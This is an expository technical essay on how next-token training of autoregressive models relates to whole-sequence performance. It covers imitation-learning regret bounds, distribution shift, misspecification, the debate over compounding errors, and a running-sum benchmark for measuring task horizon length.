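# Evaluating whole generated sequences of autoregressive models, and when guarantees from training hold in deployment

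## How sequence models are trained, run and tested

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one step at a time, and each new step depends on the steps before it. Large language models write text this way, and other models use the same method to plan how to machine a metal part, propose molecules or choose the next action of a simulated robot. Developers train most of these models to predict the next step in a recorded sequence. Users care about the whole sequence, such as a finished proof or a drive that ends without a crash. A model can predict single steps well but generate poor sequences, because in use its own output becomes part of its input, and because the situations in deployment may differ from those in the training data. Whether a good training result carries over to deployment depends on conditions that one can state exactly and sometimes check.

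### From single tokens to whole sequences

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabulary sizes vary a lot. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) examines a small model that plans manufacturing steps and a model that generates molecules. The planning model has 53 tokens, 20 of them for operations such as milling or grinding, and the molecule generator has about 2,700.

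At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary. Write $x$ for the prompt and $a_1,\dots,a_H$ for the tokens that follow. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole sequence as a product:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_H \mid x)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}P(a_h \mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{h-1})$$

If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the three-token sequence has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. This factorisation is exact. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that any distribution over sequences has this form, so a model with exactly the right next-step probabilities would also have exactly the right distribution over whole sequences. Problems arise when the next-step probabilities are only approximately right.

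Training adjusts the model to reduce its log loss. The loss on one step is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and infinite for a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the total loss over a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability of the entire sequence. Next-step training therefore fits the model to whole recorded sequences by maximum likelihood, but it does not include sequences that the model generated itself.

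That omission comes from teacher forcing, the practice of predicting each step from the recorded history. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes it as the implicit standard for language models. The model receives the full recorded text at once, and a mask hides later tokens so that each prediction depends only on the true tokens before it. Suppose the record reads "the train left at noon" and the model, after "the", puts most of its probability on "bus". This mistake raises the loss for that step, but the model still predicts the next word from "the train", so the mistake does not affect later predictions in the sequence.

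### Rollouts

In use, the model has no recorded text to return to. It picks a token, appends it to the context and repeats until it produces an end token. The complete sequence is called a rollout, or trajectory. If the model now writes "bus", every later word has to follow "the bus". Once generation departs from the reference text, later predictions depend on contexts that training may not have covered. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) calls this mismatch by its common name, exposure bias. When the resulting errors grow with sequence length, researchers call this error amplification.

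A rollout also needs a decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. The same trained weights can produce rather different sequences under the two rules, so test results under one rule may not hold under the other.

Developers of current language models first use teacher forcing, in pretraining on large text collections and fine-tuning on example answers. They then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training raises the probability of those that score well. Another method is on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and a stronger teacher model supplies the target probabilities at each point in that text. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all adopted it. Both methods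 train the model on text it generated itself, which narrows the gap between training and use, but they help less with prompts that differ from the training prompts.

### Policies have the same structure

Much of the theory comes from research on agents that act in an environment. In each state, the agent chooses an action using a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and the environment then moves to a new state. Text generation fits this description if the state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions, so next-token prediction is a special case of it, as Rohatgi and colleagues note. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) likewise treats driving, game playing and text generation as applications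 of imitation learning.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give an example of this feedback from driving. A human driver who is braking now was nearly always braking a moment ago, so a learner can predict the recorded action very well from the previous one. If the learner brakes by mistake while driving, its previous action becomes "brake", so it keeps braking. Testing on recorded drives would hardly reveal this fault, because the previous action in them is always the human's.

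A theorem about policies in general also applies to text, but a failure observed in a car need not occur in a language model, because the car's next state depends on the road and on other drivers, while the result of appending a chosen token to a text is fully predictable.

### Scores for steps and scores for runs

Per-step accuracy is the share of steps at which the model's prediction matches the record when the model is given the recorded history as input. A whole-sequence score gives one number to a finished rollout based, for example, on whether the code passes its tests or the final answer is correct. The horizon is the number of steps.

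Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, compare the two kinds of score for a model that reasons before it answers. Their training loss counts wrong tokens on correct prefixes. For the end-to-end loss, they run the model on its own prefixes and check only the last token. Neither loss determines the other, because one early mistake can make the answer wrong even if hundreds of other steps are correct, and a model that words its reasoning very differently from the record can still reach the right answer.

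The manufacturing planner shows how far the scores can diverge. In a version with only 78 training examples, Spieker and colleagues list 93.5% of tokens correct but 47.8% of sequences. With 392 examples the figures were 99.7% and 96.1%. At 1,176 examples the planner reached 100% on whole sequences from its test set, and even this left something out. On average, more than 9% of its probability still lay on continuations that greedy decoding never selects and that a sampling decoder would sometimes choose. (This is not a failure rate, since some of those continuations may be perfectly valid plans.)

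Regret is the usual whole-run measure for policies. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ over its own rollouts. The regret of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ against an expert $\pi^\star$ is $J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)$. If a drive earns 1 when it ends safely and 0 otherwise, and the expert averages 0.98 while the learner averages 0.90, the regret is 0.08. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert is optimal, so zero regret means only that the learner's average reward matches that of the expert who supplied the demonstrations.

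### The parts of a guarantee

A test score describes the cases in the test, while a guarantee is a statement that a named quantity stays within a bound for a named distribution of cases, under stated assumptions and with a stated confidence. If any of these is missing, it is unclear what the guarantee covers.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study guarantees for systems that answer only when a reliability score is high enough and otherwise abstain. They bound the error rate among the answers given, for instance at 10%, on the distribution that supplied the labelled test cases. They assume that these cases are independent draws, and that the designers fixed the scoring function, the reporting groups and the order in which to try thresholds before drawing the cases. A confidence of 95% means that at most 5% of repetitions with fresh test cases would certify a system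 that exceeds the limit, not that a particular answer has a 95% chance of being right.

Priye and colleagues calculate that if the true error rate is 5%, 179 answered cases give an 80% chance of obtaining such a certificate for the 10% limit. Certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 cases per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

The researchers also tested a shift in the distribution. In a dataset of requests to an automated assistant, 6.25% of the evaluation pool fell outside the assistant's scope, compared with 18.18% of the official test set. When they raised the out-of-scope share to 30%, the precision of an unchanged system fell to 0.753, below their default target of 0.90. The certificate was still correct, because it applied to the original mix of requests.

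Some guarantees come from theorems about training rather than from tests. Rohatgi and colleagues restate one such theorem, which bounds the distance between the model's distribution over whole sequences and the true distribution. The bound shrinks as the number of training sequences grows. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution, so the guarantee does not apply when no model in the class matches that distribution, a situation called misspecification.

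### When the distribution changes

How much can a known failure rate worsen when the inputs change? Let $Q(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in training, $P(x)$ its probability in deployment, and $f(x)$ the chance that the model fails on it. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(x)$ gives

$$\sum_x P(x)f(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x)\;\le\;\left(\max_x\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)\sum_x Q(x)f(x)$$

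The sum on the left is the expected failure rate in deployment, and the last sum is the expected rate in training. So the deployment rate is at most the training rate times the largest density ratio, which is the largest factor by which any input is more common in deployment than in training. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, give this argument for squared error. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a family of such bounds for any bounded loss.

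A model might always fail on one type of input and never on any other. If that type makes up 0.1% of the training data and 20% of deployment inputs, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 20%. The density ratio for this type is 200, so the bound is 200 times 0.1%, or 20%, which is exactly the failure rate in deployment.

The bound is often far from exact. Suppose the model handles the rare type perfectly and its 0.1% of failures are spread evenly over the remaining inputs. When those inputs shrink from 99.9% of the total to 80%, the failure rate drops to about 0.08%. The bound is still 20%, because it uses only the average failure rate and the largest ratio, not where the failures lie. Without knowing where they lie, there is little room to improve the bound. Mansour and colleagues show that for any classifier that makes some errors, one can shift weight onto the inputs it gets wrong to construct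 a new distribution on which its error comes close to their upper bounds.

A single extreme ratio can make the bound useless. With a ratio of 200, a training failure rate of 1% gives a limit of 200%. Another bound in the same family is less sensitive to extreme ratios. It uses the average ratio over deployment inputs instead of the largest, multiplies it by the training failure rate, and takes the square root. In the first example the average ratio is about 40.6, which gives a limit of 20.2%.

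Everything above requires every input that occurs in deployment to be in the support of the training distribution, meaning that the distribution gives it non-zero probability. If the troublesome type never occurs in training, the ratio has zero in its denominator and no bound follows. Two models that agree on every training input but differ completely on the missing type would also have identical training scores. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the related point that without this support, training data cannot reliably estimate the failure rate in deployment unless one makes a further assumption, such as that the new inputs resemble the old in the ways that matter.

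### Three ways a guarantee fails to carry over

Shifted inputs are the most familiar cause. Users may make new kinds of requests, or the model may create the shift itself when its own writing or driving produces histories that are rare in the training data. Spencer and colleagues apply the density ratio to this second case, comparing how often the learner visits a state with how often the expert did. The ratio is infinite for a state that the learner visits but the expert never did. If the ratios are finite and known, engineers can weight the training cases to match deployment or accept the looser bound. Both remedies assume that the same input still has the same correct answer. In experiments by Priye and colleagues where the correct answers changed but the inputs did not, the density ratios gave no information for correcting the model, and only new labels helped.

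An intervention sets a variable from outside, while an observation records the value it takes, and data about one do not automatically answer questions about the other. Observational data can lack support for a question about an intervention even when every input is familiar. If a dispatcher program has always sent mathematics questions to model A, its logs may hold millions of such questions, but they cannot show what would happen if it sent them to model B. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) states the requirement that, in every situation, the old policy must give non-zero probability to each action the new policy might take. More logs from the same dispatcher do not help, so someone has to try model B or infer from other evidence how it would perform.

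Non-zero probability is only the minimum requirement. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) evaluates changes to a program that assigns work to several language models, and assumes that the new policy makes no action more than $W$ times as likely as before. These ratios multiply over a run, so even $W=1.1$ allows a sequence of fifty decisions to become about 117 times as likely. Old runs can therefore be a poor guide to new ones even when the policy changes little at each step.

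The third cause is the wrong objective. The guarantee may hold in full but concern a quantity that nobody ultimately wants. Spieker and colleagues gave their molecule generator 200 short prompts and checked the results with chemistry software. Among the 90 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, roughly 66% of the probability on finished strings belonged to chemically impossible ones. For the other 110 prompts, their search found no valid molecule. Next-token training rewards similarity to recorded strings and has no separate term for chemical validity, so a guarantee about log loss does not ensure that the generated molecules are valid.

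Reinforcement learning from human feedback can involve both a wrong objective and a distribution shift. Developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that the reward model's error on the trained language model's answers is at most its error on the training answers times a factor that depends on the density ratio between the two sets. This factor grows as the language model moves away from the answers people judged, so a small error on the original comparisons guarantees less about the reward model's accuracy on the answers users receive.

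## Imitating an expert: when next-step training controls the whole run

Imitation learning is a convenient setting for studying the gap between performance on single steps and on whole runs, because the learner only has to match a demonstrator. It receives $n$ recorded runs of an expert, each $H$ steps long, and sees no rewards. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to these runs, and the policy then acts alone. Its regret is how much worse it does than the expert. Theorists have proved regret bounds that grow quadratically with $H$, linearly with $H$, or not at all. These bounds are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

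### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classical analysis. Suppose that on the states the expert visits, the learner picks a different action with average probability $\epsilon$ per step. As long as the learner agrees with the expert, it stays on states like those in the record. The chance that it departs somewhere in a run of $H$ steps is therefore at most $H\epsilon$. Training reveals nothing about what happens after a departure, so the analysis assumes the worst, which is the loss of the full range $R$ of the total reward:

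$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;R\,H\,\epsilon$$

If every step can earn up to 1, then $R=H$ and the bound is $H^2\epsilon$.

Consider a car that earns 1 for each step on the road. It leaves the road with probability 0.001 per step and never returns. Its expected loss is the sum, over all steps, of the chance that it has already left:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(1-0.999^{h}\right)$$

This comes to about 4.9 steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the loss. The corresponding upper bounds are 10 and 40 steps. At 1,000 steps the car loses about 368, but the bound is 1,000, which is uninformative because the car can't lose more steps than the drive contains.

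The quadratic growth does not depend on a crash. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{H}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

A model that copies a two-valued symbol forward behaves like this, because one copying mistake makes every later symbol wrong until another mistake flips the value back. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the formula gives 4.7 wrong symbols in 100 and 17.7 in 200. Under teacher forcing, the same model is 99.9% accurate at both lengths.

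### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The car never returns to the road because its training data do not show how. The expert stayed on the road, so the recorded drives contain no off-road states, although an expert could easily steer the car back from the verge.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to fill this gap. The expert first performs the task, and the developers train a policy on those runs. The policy then performs the task and reaches states that its own mistakes lead to. For each of these states, the expert gives the action it would have taken. The developers add these new pairs to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat, then keep the policy that does best in validation. In the early rounds, they can let the expert take over for a fraction of the steps, because a poor first policy would otherwise spend its time in states that a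 better one never visits.

How much this helps depends on recoverability. Let $Q^\star(x,a)$ be the expected future reward if the learner takes action $a$ in state $x$ and the expert acts from then on. The recoverability parameter is the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause:

$$\mu=\max_{x,a}\left[Q^\star(x,\pi^\star(x))-Q^\star(x,a)\right]$$

The bound comes from replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most $\mu$ times the probability that the two disagree at that step to the regret, so the total is at most $\mu H\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the learner's own states. If an expert can always bring the car back within 5 steps, then $\mu=5$, and an error rate of 0.001 gives a regret of at most half a step over 100 steps and one step over 200. If the road runs along a cliff, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound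 is again quadratic in $H$.

The linear bound also requires a small error rate on states that may be much harder than those the expert visits. For example, a driving policy might imitate lane keeping perfectly but be unable to represent the manoeuvres that get a car out of a ditch, however many examples the expert labels.

Keeping a human expert constantly available is expensive, but a teacher model can label text continuously. On-policy distillation uses a teacher in roughly this way to train language models. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the idea to software agents. The student and teacher share control turn by turn, and the teacher supplies the labels. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, this training scored 3.9 points above the strongest competing method for a 4-billion-parameter student and 3.6 points above it for an 8-billion-parameter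 student.

### Log loss and the distribution over whole runs

Foster and colleagues showed that much of the gap between cloning an expert and learning by interacting with one came from the analysis. For more than a decade, the standard view had been that cloning's error grows quadratically with the horizon and that only interaction with the expert can reduce this growth. But training a policy with log loss is maximum likelihood over whole runs, just as it is for text, because the environment's probabilities are the same for every policy. Standard theorems on maximum likelihood therefore apply directly to runs.

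Those theorems measure error by the Hellinger distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over sequences $\tau$, its square is

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no sequence in common. Let $\Pi$ be the class of policies that training can choose from, and $|\Pi|$ their number. If the expert's policy is in the class, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

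$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star})\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.0034, whether the runs have 50 steps or 5,000. (A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, and for such classes a measure of complexity replaces $\log|\Pi|$.)

A small Hellinger distance protects every score one might care about. Let $r(\tau)$ be any score between 0 and 1, such as whether a proof is correct. Then

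$$\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_\tau|P(\tau)-Q(\tau)|\;=\;\tfrac12\sum_\tau\left|\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right|\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}+\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)\;\le\;D_H(P,Q)$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the squares of the sums $\sqrt{P}+\sqrt{Q}$ add up to at most 4. In the example, $D_H$ is about 0.058, so if the expert finishes 98% of its drives safely, the learner finishes at least 92% safely. This bound doesn't require anyone to know the score during training.

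For a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove a stronger bound of $4R\,D_H^2$ on the regret, or about 0.013 here with $R=1$. Their proof uses the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in a run. Until the first disagreement, both have produced the same history, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the learner generates the run. The change of distribution that drives the classical analysis therefore adds nothing to the bound.

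An example also shows why length drops out. If a candidate policy would disagree with the expert somewhere in 10% of runs, each demonstration has a 10% chance of exposing it, however long the demonstration is. The chance that 100 demonstrations all miss it is about 0.003%.

The classical bound is still true, but its growth with the horizon assumes a fixed error per step. With a fixed number of whole demonstrations, the error per run stays roughly fixed, so the error per step has to shrink as runs get longer. If the car's drives double from 100 steps to 200 and its chance of leaving the road halves to 0.0005 per step, it loses about 9.7 steps, which is 4.9% of the drive, as before. It would lose about 18.8 steps if the chance stayed at 0.001.

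### What the horizon-free bound requires

The number of candidate policies must not grow with the horizon. This is plausible for a transformer, which uses one set of weights at every position. If each step has a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ is proportional to $H$, and a factor of $H$ returns to the bound. The table shows how the bounds for a deterministic expert grow with the horizon. Each entry multiplies $L/n$, where $L$ is the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the last row, $L$ counts only the candidates for a single step.

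| Training method | Total reward at most 1 | Up to 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning that counts wrong actions | $H$ | $H^2$ |
| DAgger | $\mu H$ | $\mu H$ |
| Cloning with log loss, shared weights | $1$ | $H$ |
| Cloning with log loss, separate policy for each step | $H$ | $H^2$ |

Counting wrong actions does as well as log loss if some policy in a class of deterministic policies fits every demonstration perfectly and the optimiser finds it. If the optimiser stops slightly before reaching a perfect fit, then in the worst case counting wrong actions multiplies the remaining error by $RH$, while log loss multiplies it by only $R$.

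Human text is not deterministic, and experts who act at random are harder to imitate. For them, the regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. If the total score is between 0 and 1, the regret still does not depend on the horizon $H$. If every step earns reward, however, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with $H^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert online cannot remove this requirement in general.

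Interaction can help for reasons unrelated to the length of a run. In one construction, a run has only two steps. The expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, and its second is simple. A learner that has only recordings must master the first step, which takes a great many demonstrations. DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn from the expert how to correct the mistake at the second.

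Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction about horizons. In Walker2d, a simulation in which a two-legged figure has to walk to the right, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and then cloned it from runs of 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged 1 at every horizon. The clone's regret hardly changed with the horizon. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, it fell slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples of the same behaviour.

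Regret did grow on two other tasks, closing sequences of nested brackets with a small transformer and steering a car around obstacles on a grid. It grew mildly for the car and clearly for the brackets, where longer sequences also require a more complex expert. As a rough measure of complexity, the researchers multiplied the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices. This product rose steeply with the horizon for the brackets and only slightly for the car.

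These experiments support the theory under its own assumptions. The clones had the same architecture as their experts, so they could always represent the experts' policies, and in Walker2d and Beamrider the experts acted deterministically. A language model trained on internet text does not share an architecture with the people who wrote it, so it may not be able to represent their policies exactly.

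### When no model in the class is right

Rohatgi and colleagues study learning under misspecification, where the natural goal is to do nearly as well as the best model available:

$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star})\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star})+\text{an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}$$

They prove that with log loss the factor $C$ can grow in proportion to $H$. More data does not help, because the wrong model scores better on the training objective.

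For example, suppose training chooses between two models, and every prompt has one correct answer of $H$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. Model A is perfect on 99% of prompts and guesses every letter at random on the remaining 1%. Model B gives probability 0.01 to the correct letter at one decisive position in every answer and is perfect elsewhere. A user would prefer A, which gets about 99% of answers right, to B, which gets 1% right. B's average log loss per answer is 4.6 at any length, because only one position adds to it. A's average log loss is $0.01\times H\times\log 2$, or about $0.0069H$. Beyond roughly 664 letters, A has the higher loss, so training with unlimited data selects B.

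Changing the next-token objective may not avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that any method that fits the steps one after another by adding up per-step losses can have an error of order $H$ times that of the best model. Their proof assumes that the steps share no parameters, but transformers use the same parameters at every step. The best model in their construction also has an error of only $2^{-H}$, which is still negligible when multiplied by $H$. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that practical models lose much.

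A constant factor is possible if one gives up next-token losses. The $\rho$-estimator, a method from statistics, compares two candidates at a time by the ratio of the probabilities they give to each whole sequence. It passes this ratio through a function bounded between −1 and 1, so no single sequence can count for more than 1 in the comparison. In the two-model example, A loses to B on 1% of prompts and beats it on the other 99%, so the estimator selects A.

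The data contain the information needed to avoid error amplification, but finding the winner among all the settings of a large network may take too much computation. For a simplified family, in which each next-token distribution depends on fixed features of the text, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can reduce the error amplification factor to a constant, or even close to a constant. With a two-token vocabulary, efficient algorithms can reduce it to $H/K$ for any fixed $K$.

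Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, object to this error measure and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. This is a model's average extra log loss compared with the true distribution, which training also minimises. Under this measure, the factor for misspecification stays constant at any horizon $H$, but the error from limited data now grows in proportion to $H$, which they prove is unavoidable. They prefer this because developers can collect more data but cannot easily repair a wrong model class.

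The theorem is correct, but the two-model example suggests some caution about calling the factor $H$ an artefact of the metric, as Xu and colleagues do. At 1,000 letters B has the smaller divergence, 4.6 against 6.9, so their guarantee holds when training selects B, even though B gets 99% of its answers wrong. A small divergence guarantees good scores, because the gap in any score between 0 and 1 is at most the square root of half the divergence. At 4.6 or 6.9, however, this limit exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

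### Imperfect experts and continuous actions

On-policy distillation often beats cloning with log loss in practice, even though cloning does so well in theory. Misspecification is one possible reason, but it does not explain cases where the student and teacher have the same architecture. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation, that the teacher is noisy. In their model, the teacher follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and an error distribution with probability $\eta$, and the student should match the good policy.

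A clone trained on such data also learns to reproduce the noise. Correcting for it afterwards is hard because error-free runs become rare as the horizon grows. With $\eta=0.05$, about 0.6% of 100-step runs and 0.0035% of 200-step runs are clean. Sriraman and colleagues prove that once $\eta$ is above roughly $1/H$, the number of recorded runs needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the learner knows the noise exactly. Asking the same noisy teacher about states that the student reaches reduces the requirement to a polynomial of order $H^2$. The exponential growth does not contradict the horizon-free bound, which only guarantees matching the expert who produced the data, noise included.

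They tested the idea on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher corrupted 20% of the time. They also tested it on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher sampled at temperature 4, which makes its choices far more random than usual. Their version of on-policy distillation clearly beat both cloning and the standard version with these noisy teachers, and did about as well as them when there was little noise. Hardly anyone distils from a teacher at temperature 4, so the size of the advantage in ordinary use is uncertain.

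Robot actions are often continuous, so steering angles of 0.300 and 0.301 count as different actions. Two deterministic policies that differ even this slightly at every step never produce the same run, so the Hellinger distance between them is at its maximum. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that there are control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with $H$. This holds even though the expert is smooth and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out on their own.

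The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the data. Each system's expert keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would fail to imitate either expert. In the paper's simulation of such a system, zero input and random input produced larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller errors by the end.

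Walker2d also has continuous actions, but regret there stayed flat. The exponential result concerns the worst systems in a family, and walking in a simulator need not be one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that plain cloning can succeed when the expert data cover a wide enough range of states, and that their lower bound does not apply to action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time.

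Predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states is enough to get the benefit of chunking, so having fewer decisions per run cannot be the explanation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares chunking with delayed policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an older state. The delayed policies performed comparably, and in the theory they reduce an error of order $2^H$ by exactly as much as chunking does.

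### Must errors compound in language models?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a well-known argument that they must. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from 2024, he says that every token has some probability of taking the answer out of the set of reasonable answers. If that probability is $e$ and errors are independent, which he himself calls "a very strong assumption", an answer of $n$ tokens stays reasonable with probability

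$$(1-e)^n$$

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that half of all answers have failed after about 70 tokens at $e=1\%$ and after about 700 at $e=0.1\%$. He notes that the formula assumes that the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and nothing later repairs them.

LeCun's argument depends less on independent errors than his caveat implies. Suppose that at every step, the chance of a fatal error is at least $e$ if none has occurred before. Then the chance of surviving $n$ steps is at most $(1-e)^n$, however the errors depend on one another. The argument does require the error rate to have a fixed positive minimum and errors to be permanent.

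The horizon-free bound removes the floor. Suppose training on whole runs of length $H$ limits the chance of any departure to about 10%. The average error rate per step is then about $0.1/H$, and the chance of a run without errors, $(1-0.1/H)^H$, is about 0.90 for both 100 and 10,000 steps. This holds only if the model class contains the true distribution, the developers have enough complete sequences of the relevant length, and prompts in use come from the same distribution as in training. The results for the two lengths are also for different models, each trained at its own length. A single model trained on 100-step runs has no such guarantee when it generates 10,000 steps. If its error rate stayed at 0.001 per step and no error were repaired, its chance of completing the longer run successfully would be about 0.005%.

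Part of LeCun's conclusion still holds under misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues give cases in which the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger error of $\epsilon^2$, while the model chosen by log loss has an error of order $\min(1,\epsilon^2H)$. If $\epsilon^2$ stays fixed as the sequence length $H$ increases, the second error grows much like $1-(1-\epsilon^2)^H$, the failure curve in LeCun's argument. Next-token training with a limited model can produce this growth, but generating text one token at a time does not by itself cause it, since the class contains a better autoregressive model.

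Whether errors are permanent depends on the task and the score. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.001 per step and, once off track, returns with probability 0.1 per step. Its chance of being off track levels off at about 1%, however long the sequence gets. A reasoning model that corrects a mistake can still give the right final answer, but if the score requires every token to match a reference, a later correction doesn't help. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) takes this stricter view. It defines distance so that extending two sequences never brings them closer together, which means later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. This definition suits exact copying better than it suits mathematics or conversation.

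The error rate also differs between tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most tokens follow almost automatically from syntax and context, and that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. If a 1,000-token text has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are always correct, the whole text is correct with probability 0.82. If every token had a 1% error rate, that probability would be about 0.00004. It still falls exponentially, though more slowly, if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length.

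In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun also makes an argument that doesn't depend on these assumptions. He says fine-tuning may cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining prompts are so varied that training can never cover them all. His argument concerns distribution shift, which the bounds above don't address because they all assume that prompts in use resemble those in training.

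The dispute over whether errors compound can be tested. Miranda proposes measuring how often a model succeeds at outputs of different lengths, using a strict checker such as the proof assistant Lean, and then comparing whether $(1-e)^n$ or a formula that allows for recovery from errors fits the results better.

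## Keeping a running sum: how many steps a language model completes without error

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures how the success of language models falls as a task gets longer. The task is adding up a list of numbers, which is about as simple as a long task can be. The paper starts from the same formula as LeCun's argument that errors must compound, but solves it for the number of steps a model can complete before its success rate drops below a chosen level.

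### From step accuracy to horizon length

Let $p$ be the chance that a model gets a step right. Under the assumptions of LeCun's formula (a constant error rate, independent errors and no repair), the model completes $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$. Sinha and colleagues define the horizon length $H_s$ as the first step at which the success rate falls below $s$. Setting $p^t=s$ and taking logarithms gives

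$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

rounded up to a whole step. For $p=0.99$ and $s=0.5$, this is $-0.6931/-0.01005$, or 69 steps. For $p=0.999$ it is 693.

| Step accuracy | Horizon length at 50% success | Horizon length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 224 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 2,232 |

When errors are rare, the horizon length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but it makes tasks feasible that are ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that slowing gains on short benchmarks can hide rapid progress on long tasks. If the 50% horizon length starts at one step and doubles with each generation of models, the step accuracies are 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%.

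Short tests are therefore also weak evidence of performance on long tasks. A model with a true step accuracy of 97% has about a 5% chance of getting every step right in a test of 100 single steps. A perfect model would get the same score, but its horizon length is unlimited, while the 97% model's 50% horizon length is only 23 steps.

One can check the formula without knowing $p$, because it implies that the horizon length at 50% success should be $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8$, or about 3.1, times the horizon length at 80%.

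### The running-sum test

In the test, the model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. On every turn it gets one or more of these words, looks up their values, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. Sinha and colleagues wanted to isolate execution, the ability to carry out a plan. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the model needs, and the words supply the plan, so a failure can't come from not knowing a fact or from choosing a bad strategy.

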